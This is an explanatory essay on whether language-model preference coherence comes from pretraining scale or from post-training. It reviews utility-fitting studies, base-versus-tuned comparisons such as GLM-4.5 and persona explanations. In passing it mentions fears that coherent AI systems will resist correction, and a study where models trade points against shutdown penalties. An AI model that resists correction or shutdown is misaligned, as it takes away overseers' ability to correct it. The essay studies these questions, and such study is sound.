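# Does Language Model Coherence Come from Pretraining Scale or from Post-Training?

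## Two explanations for the same trend

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software samples an answer from those probabilities one token at a time. Asking the same question twenty times can therefore produce several different answers. *Coherence* is the degree to which a model's choices are consistent across questions, wordings and repeated samples.

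Larger models often look more coherent. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), for example, reported that models' preferences become more coherent with scale. But the larger models that researchers have measured usually also differed in their post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Either size or post-training could therefore explain the trend.

Forecasts of advanced AI depend partly on which explanation is right. If coherence comes from pretraining scale, larger training runs will produce systems with increasingly stable goals whether or not developers intend it, and people who fear that such systems will resist correction can extrapolate from the trend. If it comes from post-training, developers have some control over how coherent a system becomes and around which goals, and extrapolating from model size is a poor way to predict how coherent future systems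 will be.

### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust a network's parameters, the numbers that fix its behavior, until it predicts each next token well. The text runs to trillions of tokens, much of it from the web. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute publishes its data and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a main run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and general knowledge, and finally 50 or 100 billion that prepare the model for long documents. Here, *pretraining scale* means parameter count, data and computation, which tend to grow together but don't have to.

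The result is a base model, which can continue documents of every kind but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a remark about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute built from that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The two models have the same parameter count and the same pretraining, so the difference between their answers comes from post-training, which is all training after pretraining.

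Lambert divides post-training into three methods. One is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example requests with good responses and train the model to predict the responses token by token. SFT uses the same learning rule as pretraining, but on a much narrower kind of text, and it mainly teaches the model the question-and-answer format.

Preference optimization trains a model on whole responses. People or a reward model (a separate network that predicts people's judgments) compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more probable and the worse one less probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, while direct preference optimization (DPO) learns directly from the compared pairs. Lambert describes the effect as largely one of style, along with preferences that are hard to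 quantify.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a model on results that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the ones that succeed. The reward depends only on the result, so it doesn't constrain how the answer is written.

Developers do not always apply the methods in this order. Apertus 1.5 8B, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before DPO. The Allen Institute applied only reinforcement learning to the base model for one branch of Olmo 3.

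### Coherence when the answers are probabilities

Suppose a researcher asks a model which of two outcomes it prefers, x or y, and allows only the reply A or B. The researcher measures the probability p that the model chooses x, either from repeated samples or directly from the network's output. Two independent samples agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 when p is 0 or 1 and one half when p is 0.5. *Decisiveness* is how close p is to 0 or 1.

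Decisiveness alone is weak evidence of values. A model that always answers "A" is perfectly decisive, but its choice reverses when the researcher swaps the options. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ask each question in both orders and pool the replies. They also caution that growing decisiveness does not show whether the preferences are coherent or randomly arranged.

Whether choices fit together is a question about several of them at once. A common test supposes that each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the model favors it, and that this number varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility on that occasion. This gives

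P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Researchers fit the means and variances to many choices and check how well they predict the rest.

Suppose a model picks x over y 60% of the time and y over z 60% of the time. If all the variances are equal, the formula implies that it should pick x over z about 69% of the time. A model that does so is coherent, even though it is unsure about every question. Another model might pick x over y, y over z and z over x, each 95% of the time. That model is decisive but incoherent, because no set of utilities can produce such a cycle. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports something similar in some models, which made individual choices with probabilities near 0 or 1 but did not follow a consistent order across those choices when one of the options was varied gradually.

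### What could make a model more coherent

The simplest explanation is parameter count. A larger network can represent finer distinctions between outcomes, recognize when two questions differ only in wording, and rank the outcomes the same way in both. If this explanation is right, base models should already show the gain in coherence before post-training.

The persona concentration explanation starts with the pretraining text, whose writers disagree with each other about nearly everything. A base model can continue a question in the voice of any of them, so it can take on many personas, which are characters with their own traits and opinions. This idea has a long line of supporters, whom Ajayi and colleagues review. In a recent version, the persona selection model, post-training picks one assistant from the characters that pretraining made available. Answers then agree because they come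 from the same character, even if the network's ability has not changed.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning could raise coherence without anyone choosing a character for the model. Training moves probability toward whatever earned reward, so repeated attempts at a task come to resemble each other. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 14 pairs of base and post-trained models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, running each model 128 times on every task. On WebShop, a simulated online store, post-training made Google's Gemma 4 31B more consistent in both success and failure. The share of tasks with mixed results fell from 87.6% to 30.0%, while tasks the model always solved rose from none to 26.0% and tasks it never solved rose from 12.4% to 44.0%. The developers have not published the full training recipes for these models, so the result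 cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning in particular.

The last possible explanation is an interaction, in which size gives a model the ability to act consistently and post-training brings that ability out. In that case, neither would do much alone.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how persona concentration and size can come apart. Take a base model and one yes-or-no question, and suppose that each sample comes from one of its personas at random. Half of the personas say yes with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. Count yes as 1 and no as 0. The model says yes half the time overall, so the variance of its answer is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The law of total variance divides that figure into two parts:

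Var(answer) = E[Var(answer | persona)] + Var(E[answer | persona]).

The variance within personas is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both halves. The variance between personas is 0.4² = 0.16, because their average answers, 0.9 and 0.1, are each 0.4 away from the overall average of 0.5.

Post-training that concentrates the model on any one of these personas removes the variance between personas, and the total falls to 0.09. If instead the mixture stays the same and extra size makes the simulation of every persona perfect, half of them always say yes and half always say no. The variance within personas falls to 0, but the variance between them grows to 0.25, so the total is still 0.25 and someone who only sampled answers would see no improvement. With both changes, the variance is 0. In this example, size does not make the base model steadier but removes the remaining 0.09 from the post-trained one, so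 the effects of size and post-training interact.

The illustration assumes that better simulation means more extreme probabilities. A faithful simulation of an undecided person would stay near 0.5, so increasing model size would remove less inconsistency. The illustration also covers only one question, and a persona that always gives the same answer to each question can still have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

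### Why a series of released models cannot separate the explanations

The difficulty is clearest for models that companies offer only as a service, without a base version. Naboulsi (2026) points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that researchers cannot compare the same model with and without post-training in these cases. A comparison of ten such models includes none without post-training.

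Families with downloadable weights often include base models, but their members differ in more than parameter count, including in how much data they were trained on. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google pretrained the 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, the 4-billion model on 4 trillion, the 12-billion model on 12 trillion and the 27-billion model on 14 trillion. At best, a trend across these models shows the effect of pretraining scale, which combines parameter count and data.

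The amount and kind of post-training also vary between models in the same family, even in families that publish nearly everything. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier Allen Institute family, lists a maximum of 100,000 episodes of outcome-based reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter model and 200,000 for the 13-billion one. The institute later post-trained a 32-billion model with separately chosen settings and a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The gap is wider in Alibaba's Qwen3. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the flagship models went through four stages of post-training, while the smaller ones learned from the large models' outputs, using about a tenth of the compute.

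Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so the smaller model's size is no longer a clear measure of the scale behind it. Mistral's Ministral 3 family has three sizes (3, 8 and 14 billion parameters), with a base, an instruction-tuned and a reasoning version of each, but its base models were not trained independently. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the company made all three from one parent of 24 billion parameters. Mistral cut the parent down to 14 billion, then that model to 8 and then to 3, and used the parent as teacher each time. Ordinary fine-tuning left the smallest reasoning model verbose and prone to endless repetition, so Mistral distilled it from another, larger reasoning model.

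These differences can make the effect of size look smaller or larger than it is. A small model trained to imitate a consistent, post-trained teacher may inherit that consistency, which would hide an effect of size. The effect would be exaggerated if small models received less post-training than their larger relatives. Ajayi and colleagues, whose results bear on the claim about scale, acknowledge that distillation makes the causal role of size hard to investigate.

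Newer releases still have this problem. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) covers five models from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, and Google followed much the same pretraining and post-training approach as for Gemma 3, with a reasoning mode added. The choice of horizontal axis on a graph can make the problem worse. Mazeika and colleagues plot several trends against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More parameters, better data and more post-training can each raise that score.

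### A grid of sizes and training stages

An experiment could separate the two explanations by training models of several sizes on the same pretraining data, with no distillation between them. Each model would take the same coherence test as a base model, then again after instruction tuning, after preference optimization and after outcome-based reinforcement learning. The experiment would also test base models of each size that received only the reinforcement learning. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of results.

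| If coherence comes from | Base models, small to large | One size, after instruction tuning and preference optimization | One size, after outcome-based reinforcement learning alone | Gap between sizes after all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Rises | Hardly moves | Hardly moves | As wide as between the base models |
| Persona concentration | Flat | Jumps at every size | Hardly moves | Narrow |
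| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | Flat | Hardly moves | Rises with the amount of training | Narrow, if the amount is equal |
| Size and post-training together | Nearly flat | Rises a little in small models, a lot in large ones | The same, if this is the training that matters | Wide |

Much of the raw material is public. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists checkpoints, versions of a model saved at successive stages of training, for OLMo 2 at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and for Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion, but the training recipe still differs between sizes. Naboulsi made a cleaner comparison with the Tülu 3 models, which apply the same recipe to Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. To study invented references, he put 900 questions to each checkpoint under four prompts, which gave 3,600 answers per checkpoint. One of his simpler measurements, the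 share of answers with at least one citation, shows how to read a grid of model sizes and training stages.

| Parameters | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference optimization | After outcome-based reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| 70 billion | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |

Post-training adds 59.0 points to the small model and 65.5 to the large one. The 6.5-point difference is the interaction between model size and post-training. The large base model has nearly nine times as many parameters as the small one, but their scores differ by less than three points. These scores measure source citation, not coherence, though the same arithmetic would apply to a measure of coherence.

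The table has a column for reinforcement learning alone because a stage's effect can depend on the stages before it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, for 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters. On average, models with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the base model's diversity, against 38% and 34% at the end of the two full pipelines. The same reinforcement learning method slightly raised diversity in one of those pipelines and slightly lowered it in the other. The effect of a final reinforcement learning stage is therefore little evidence of what such training does to an untouched base model. Diversity of answers is also related to coherence but distinct from it, since a model can word one view in many ways or contradict itself in similar words.

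Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning into the middle phase of Olmo 3's pretraining to prepare the model for post-training. A base model may therefore already behave somewhat like an assistant, and comparing it with a post-trained model would then understate the effect of training on such data.

Base models are also hard to test fairly. In Naboulsi's study, only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, and he warns that its low rate of invented citations partly reflects a failure to follow the instruction to cite. A base model could score low on coherence for the same reason, if it continues the text of a question instead of choosing A or B. Oh and colleagues gave eight base models a light harness, which combined a plain system prompt with tolerant rules for reading their output. The models' average success rate on a single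 attempt rose from 5.6% to 15.6% on one tool-use benchmark. The same harness lowered the scores of post-trained models, so a prompt that suits one type of model can lower the scores of the other.

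## Preference coherence across chat models of rising ability

The claim that preferences become more coherent as models grow comes mainly from an experiment Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2025. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world. Some were personal, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others affected everyone, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike. Each prompt gave a model two descriptions, asked which state it would prefer, and allowed only the reply A or B.

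### From answers to utilities

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask every model about. Mazeika and colleagues instead asked each model about 8,965 pairs, according to the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper. For each pair, they drew ten answers for each order of the two options, or about 179,000 answers per model. A program picked the pairs in batches. It started with random pairs, fitted utilities to the answers, and then mostly chose pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

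The utilities come from the bell-curve model described earlier, which gives each outcome a mean μ and a variance σ². Here is one pair with invented numbers. Suppose the fit gives a pet parrot a mean of 1.0 and a kayak a mean of 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. Then

P(parrot over kayak) = Φ( (1.0 − 0.2) / √(0.5 + 0.5) ) = Φ(0.8) ≈ 0.79,

so about 16 of the 20 answers should favor the parrot. With variances of 0.08 the same gap in means would give Φ(2), or about 0.98. The fitting program works in the other direction, adjusting 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones.

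The researchers tested the fit on randomly chosen pairs that the program had not used. Their main measure of coherence is the utility model's accuracy, the share of these pairs for which the fitted utilities and the language model's answers favored the same option.

Asking in both orders matters because chat models have position habits. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Pooling the two orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, which the utility model treats as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the habit does express indifference. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. They also found that pooling improved the fit of the utilities across many models. The car example is better evidence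 for their interpretation, since pooling would improve the fit whatever caused the habit.

### What the chat models did

The conference version compares GPT-4o with a baseline that picks A or B at random. It also gives the correlation across models between each measure and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Measure | Random baseline | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
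| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of the fitted utilities | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |
| Probability of a preference cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% | −0.79 (on a logarithmic scale) |

Average confidence measures decisiveness. It is the share of answers that go to the more popular option in a pair, averaged over pairs. Answering at random scores 58.7% rather than 50% because twenty random answers seldom split evenly. The researchers estimated how often preference cycles occur by drawing random triples of outcomes. They write that the rate drops below 1% in the largest models, but GPT-4o's rate works out to about 2.5%.

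They then tested whether the utilities follow the rule of expected utility, under which a gamble's utility is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. To use invented numbers again, if a model's utility is 0.6 for receiving $100 and −0.4 for receiving nothing, an even chance of each should have a utility of 0.1. They measured the utility of each gamble with more forced choices and compared it with the calculated value. The average error shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. The correlation was weaker (−0.68) when the prompt didn't state the odds and the model had to estimate them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be roughly the weighted average over the possible candidates.

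Another test replaced the A-or-B format with open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The researchers checked whether the model's answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The share of matches rose with MMLU score and passed 60% in the largest models. That is far more agreement than chance would produce among many paintings, but up to 40% of those models' answers still did not match the option with the highest utility.

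They also used linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating an outcome's utility from a network's internal activity. In the smaller Llama chat models, the probes' accuracy was near chance. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it was close to that of utilities fitted directly to the model's answers.

GPT-4o's accuracy of 92% is hard to explain unless its preferences have some order, because utilities fitted to decisive but random answers would be right on only about 50% of new pairs. The rise in accuracy across models is harder to interpret, because accuracy depends on both how ordered a model's preferences are and how decisive its answers are. Suppose a model's choices follow a perfectly coherent set of utilities, and on one pair its true probability of choosing x over y is 0.55. In twenty samples, x wins a majority only 59% of the time, y wins 25% of the time, and the answers tie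 16% of the time. Even the correct utilities would therefore often fail to predict the recorded winner on such pairs. A model with mild preferences scores worse than one with strong preferences, even if both are equally coherent. Confidence correlates with MMLU more strongly than accuracy does, so some of the rise in accuracy may reflect more decisive answers. Post-training can make answers more decisive without changing the order of the preferences.

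### The horizontal axis

Mazeika and colleagues describe these results as coherence emerging with scale. *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, an AI Safety Newsletter summary from the Center for AI Safety, where several of them work, also says that structured preferences emerge with scale. But the horizontal axis of the paper's main plots is MMLU score, not parameter count or training compute.

The conference version lists 21 of the models in order of MMLU score, and a higher-ranked model is not always larger. Llama 2 13B ranks below Gemma 2 2B, which has about a fifth as many parameters. Llama 3.3 70B ranks above Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same number of parameters, and Qwen2.5 72B comes between them.

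The appendix lists 33 models, but the main text mentions 23. The appendix describes them all as chat models, and every one has been through post-training. Five are commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The other 28 are downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. The list includes no base models, although base versions existed for at least some of the models, including Llama 3.1 405B and the OLMo 2 models.

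So the experiment supports the claim that, among post-trained models, those that score higher on a knowledge test have more orderly preferences. This is a narrower claim than the one about scale. All four explanations from the previous section predict this pattern, and telling them apart would require coherence scores for base models of several sizes.

Some of the measures also depend more directly on knowledge than on values. To value a bet on the 2028 election correctly, a model needs to know who the candidates are and how likely each is to win. A weak model could value the bet incorrectly even if its preferences between the candidates were perfectly stable. Results on such measures should therefore improve with MMLU score, whether or not the preferences themselves change.

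One experiment changed a model's training while holding its size fixed. Mazeika and colleagues used other model calls to simulate a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, and recorded how its members voted on pairs of outcomes. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,196 of these questions. On new questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of its open-ended answers that matched its highest-utility outcome fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. A modest amount of further post-training was thus enough to change the model's preferences, and its open-ended answers matched the new preferences about as closely as they had matched the old ones. Because the starting model was already a chat model, the experiment does not show how much of its coherence came from the base model.

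### Why do the models' utilities converge?

Models with higher MMLU scores also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues measured this by comparing the models' lists of 500 utilities. They then measured how much each model's utilities differed from those of the four models with the nearest scores. This difference shrank as MMLU score rose, with a correlation of −0.98. They suggest that overlapping pretraining data drives the convergence, by analogy with earlier findings that large models come to represent facts in similar ways.

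Shared training data is a plausible cause of the convergence, but the design cannot confirm it. That would require varying the data, for instance by comparing models trained on very different text. The researchers did not do this or measure how much the models' training data overlap. Developers also trained all of the models to act as helpful assistants. If stronger models receive more of this training, or if developers train new models on the outputs of older ones, post-training alone could bring their preferences together.

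Noise could account for some of the rise in similarity with ability. If two models had identical true preferences, their fitted utilities would correlate at only 0.5 if random error made up half the variance in each set, and at 0.9 if it made up a tenth. Less capable models are less consistent, so their fitted utilities probably contain more error. Similarity would then rise with ability even if the models' underlying preferences had not become more alike.

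In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a separate problem that is especially relevant to convergence. The prompts do not set a common starting point, so each model assumes its own. A model that believes cancer has already been cured might assign little utility to news of a cure, even if it cares about cancer as much as the other models do. The researchers report little distortion from this in practice.

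Testing base models would also help explain why utilities converge across chat models. Pretraining data would be the natural explanation if the base versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma already had similar utilities, and more similar ones at larger sizes. It would explain much less if their utilities converged only after post-training.

### One model, many utility functions

The most direct evidence about personas comes from a side experiment that used a single network. To place the models on a political map, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct play more than 30 politicians and party averages by adding a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual forced choice. They then fitted utilities for 150 US policy proposals to each character's answers.

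The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left of the Democratic Party, correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. Parameter count, pretraining and post-training were the same in every case, so the difference came from the prompt alone.

The 0.98 correlation also suggests that these simulated preferences were orderly. Random error in either list would lower the correlation, so if the errors in the two lists were independent, neither list can contain more than about 4% error. The 0.13 correlation is harder to interpret alone, since a noisy imitation of Trump would also correlate weakly with Sanders. However, a statistical summary of the political utilities, covering the politicians and the ordinary chat models together, placed them along a clear left-to-right dimension that accounted for 74% of the variation, so the low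 correlation probably reflects different views more than noise.

A utility function fitted to a chat model therefore describes the model together with the character it is playing. That character is usually the assistant unless a persona prompt replaces it, which a single sentence can do. Mazeika and colleagues found that the default preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were very stable under other changes, including translation into six other languages, typing errors, new labels for the options and long software logs placed before the question.

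The result fits the persona concentration explanation without proving it. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had already been through post-training, which may have taught it to play characters on request. How well its base version would hold a character under the same prompts is a separate question. If base models do contain many orderly personas, though, their overall answers could look disorderly for a reason unrelated to ability. Suppose that each answer comes from one of three personas, chosen at random:

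- the first ranks x above y above z;
- the second ranks y above z above x;
- the third ranks z above x above y.

Each of the three personas is coherent, but two of them prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. Over many samples, the model would choose x over y, y over z and z over x, each about 67% of the time. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox. Post-training that settled on any one of the personas would remove the cycle without improving any persona's ranking. The fall in cycles that Mazeika and colleagues observed could therefore come from better rankings or from fewer personas, and the cycle rate alone does not distinguish the two.

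### Later tests, and the missing base models

Later work has reproduced the main finding on newer chat models. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *do llms have desires*, researchers repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven recent models and found coherent preferences in all of them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), apparently the full write-up of the same work, reports that the fitted utilities predicted more than 85% of held-out choices in each of 28 combinations of a model and a subject area.

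The same researchers then tested whether these preferences affect how hard a model works. They gave the models four writing tasks, including persuasive essays and grant abstracts, and framed each as a competition in which good work would bring about an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's preferences. A panel of three judge models found no task on which any model wrote reliably better for an outcome it preferred. Telling the models to try harder improved their writing on all four tasks. Forced choices can therefore reveal an orderly ranking that has little influence on other behavior, which limits what the 60% of free-form answers that matched can show about goals.

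Chat models do worse on other tests of coherence. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or reduced computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. One version replaced the penalty with a reward of free time for choosing 2. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario showed what the researchers considered a meaningful trade-off. They detected no trade-off in 26, but a model that consistently took the most points would also fall into this group. The unstable switching in 45.8% of cases is better evidence of incoherence. In their test with graded choices, Ajayi and colleagues found that coherence did not rise steadily with capability.

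It is less clear whether anyone has repeated the original experiment on base models. When a reader of the LessWrong post asked about models with only pretraining, its author replied that all the forced-choice utility studies they knew of had used post-trained models, and that it would be interesting to test base models. The limitations that Mazeika and colleagues list in their conference version concern the missing common starting point, the use of models in place of human participants, and moral rules that utilities express badly. They do not include the lack of base models.

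A replication on base models would need a different way of collecting answers, since a base model may not reply with A or B when told to. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which compares checkpoints, adapts the forced-choice method to read the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers as its next token, so the model doesn't have to reply in the right format. But a base model may still put its probability on A or B without treating the text as a question about its preferences.

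*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a problem with comparing base and instruction-tuned models on a related task, scoring text against written criteria. It concludes that base models of the sizes tested could not do the task at all, so the gap between a base model and its instruction-tuned version reflected both learning the task and any change in judgment. One 8-billion-parameter base model gave only scores of 0 or 10, so it would have looked very decisive on a measure of decisiveness despite being unable to do the task.

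## A base model and its tuned sibling on graded choices

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi and colleagues give a forced-choice test to 16 model configurations, including a base model and the assistant its developer built from it. A model that prefers outcome A to outcome B should also prefer an improved version of A to B, so the test improves an outcome step by step and checks whether the model's choices reflect the improvements. *Utility Engineering* instead checked whether choices among a fixed list of outcomes were consistent with one another.

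### From one outcome to a ladder

The researchers took outcomes from the list Mazeika and colleagues used, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each. The seven versions form a ladder from the worst at tier 1 to the best at tier 7, with the original at tier 4. For "A human is happy for ten minutes", tier 1 is a faint flicker of contentment, tier 6 matches the happiest moment of the person's life, and tier 7 exceeds it. The researchers left out sums of money, yes-or-no policies and outcomes with no clear better direction, such as AI companions overtaking dating apps in popularity.

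OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked 146 candidate ladders in three ways. It had to pick the higher tier in at least 95% of direct comparisons, judge whether each step changed only the intended property, and put the seven shuffled versions in exactly the intended order. One hundred ladders passed all three checks, but the check on individual steps was lenient. GPT-5.5 found every step clean in only 9 of the 146 ladders and was inconclusive on 115, and the researchers counted both groups as passing. At least 91 of the final 100 ladders therefore contain a step that GPT-5.5 did not clearly approve. Some apparent incoherence may come from these steps rather than the models.

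Each model then compared every tier of every ladder with the same 30 fixed statements, choosing between the tier and the statement 20 times, ten in each order. That makes 7 × 30 × 20 = 4,200 choices per ladder and 420,000 per model. A tier's win rate against a statement is the share of those 20 choices in which the model picked the tier. For each ladder and fixed statement, the seven win rates form a curve, so each model produces 3,000 curves.

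### Scoring a curve

The main score is *strict monotonicity*, the share of curves on which the win rate never falls from one tier to the next. Two invented curves show how it works:

- (0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85) passes.
- (0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.40, 0.70, 0.85) fails, because the win rate slips from 0.45 to 0.40 at tier 5.

Isotonic R² is more forgiving. It finds the closest curve that never falls and measures how much of the variation in the win rates that curve accounts for. For the failing example, the closest such curve replaces 0.45 and 0.40 with 0.425 each. The squared errors add up to 0.00125, against a total variation of about 0.489 around the mean, so

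R² = 1 − 0.00125 / 0.489 ≈ 0.997.

The published figures use a two-way version, which also fits a curve that never rises and keeps the better of the two results. A model that consistently preferred the worse versions would therefore score 1.

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks for an ordered trend in the individual choices. It compares each choice at one tier with each choice at a higher tier and counts how often the higher tier won and the lower one lost. The score is the share of curves where this count is significantly higher than expected by chance at the 5% level. The supplement defines the test to count only rising trends.

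Finally, a regression trained on 80% of the pairings of tiers and statements predicts the choices in the other 20%. A ladder counts as predictive if the regression predicts these choices better with the true tier numbers than with shuffled ones.

GLM-4.5, the assistant in the sibling pair, failed the test when the alternative was saving one alligator from death. Its win rate on the happiness ladder fell between tiers 3 and 4 and again between tiers 6 and 7. A fall like this can reveal a preference cycle, in which a model picks tier 4 over tier 3, tier 3 over the alligator, and the alligator over tier 4, but only if the win rate crosses one half. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 also fails the test, although the model still prefers both tiers to the alligator. The failure rate is therefore an upper limit on how often this kind of cycle occurs.

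### GLM-4.5 before and after tuning

*GLM-4.5* (Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, 2025) describes a model with 355 billion parameters. The base version was trained without instruction data, which makes it a cleaner starting point than Olmo 3. The tuned version can either reason at length before answering or reply directly.

| Measure | Base model | Hybrid, reasoning off | Hybrid, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
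| Strict monotonicity | 10.1% | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Isotonic R² (two-way) | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.955 |
| Curves with a significant ordered trend | 87.4% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Predictive ladders | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| Accuracy of held-out predictions (AUC) | 0.794 | 0.942 | 0.952 |

The two versions have the same number of parameters but differ by 69 points on strict monotonicity, so parameter count cannot explain the gap. Yet on three of the other four measures, the base model's choices track the tiers about as regularly as the hybrid's. The base model does worse on the fourth, AUC, which is the probability that the regression ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss.

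Strict monotonicity magnifies differences in per-step reliability because a curve passes only if all six steps go in the right direction. If the steps were independent, a score of 10.1% would mean that each step goes in the right direction about 68% of the time (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10), and a score of 79.5% would mean about 96%.

Comparing the two models also cannot show which part of the later training mattered. Zhipu first added code repositories, synthetic reasoning and records of agents at work. It then trained separate expert models for reasoning, agent tasks and chat, and used their outputs to train a single model. Further reinforcement learning rewarded that model for following instructions, using tools correctly and pleasing human raters. The models in the first two columns of the table therefore differ by instruction tuning, preference optimization and outcome-based reinforcement learning.

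The experiment includes only this sibling pair. By contrast, an earlier paper, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), found base models more consistent than their fine-tuned versions on value questions.

### How ties reward decisiveness

Strict monotonicity allows ties but not falls. A model that always chooses the fixed statement over all seven tiers therefore passes, with the curve (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). This is reasonable when the statement describes something enormous and the tiers describe something small, but a model can also pass without responding to the tiers at all.

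With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest strict monotonicity in the experiment (80.1%) but the lowest ordered-trend score (58.0%). At least 22.1% of its curves must therefore have passed the monotonicity test without a detectable rise, so they were flat or nearly flat.

Flat curves cannot explain the GLM-4.5 gap, however. With reasoning off, the hybrid has a significant rise on 79.1% of its curves, so at most 20.9% are flat. Even if all the flat curves passed, at least 58.6% of the hybrid's curves both rose and passed, compared with at most 10.1% of the base model's.

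Models can also tie because the researchers ran the forced choices at temperature 0, a setting at which the software always picks the most probable next token. Ten repeats of the same prompt should then give nearly identical replies, so the win rate of a model that answers directly should usually be 0, 0.5 or 1. Ajayi and colleagues describe win rates near 0 or 1 as decisive commitments, but at temperature 0 a model with a 51% preference for one option would look just as committed as one with a 99% preference.

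The researchers tested the base model differently, using log-probability scoring, which measures the model's probabilities instead of its replies. The supplement does not describe how they converted those probabilities into win rates. If they used the probabilities directly, ties would almost never occur, and a dip in the third decimal place would be enough for a curve to fail.

An example with invented numbers shows the possible effect. Suppose a model chooses the tier over the fixed statement with these probabilities, whichever option comes first:

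(0.55, 0.60, 0.58, 0.70, 0.75, 0.74, 0.80).

When choices are scored by probability, the curve falls twice and fails. At temperature 0, the same model with the same preferences picks the tier every time, so the curve becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and passes.

The published averages offer a clue about which method the researchers used. Suppose they had recorded only the base model's more probable reply in each order. Its win rates could then only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and any fall would be at least 0.5. The best R² that a generally rising curve with such a fall can reach is about 0.92, for instance with (0, 0, 0.5, 0, 1, 1, 1). Since 89.9% of the base model's curves failed, its average could be no higher than

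0.101 × 1 + 0.899 × 0.917 ≈ 0.93,

but the reported average is 0.964. Either the win rates were more finely graded, so that small dips could fail a curve, or many curves fell steadily and scored well on the two-way R².

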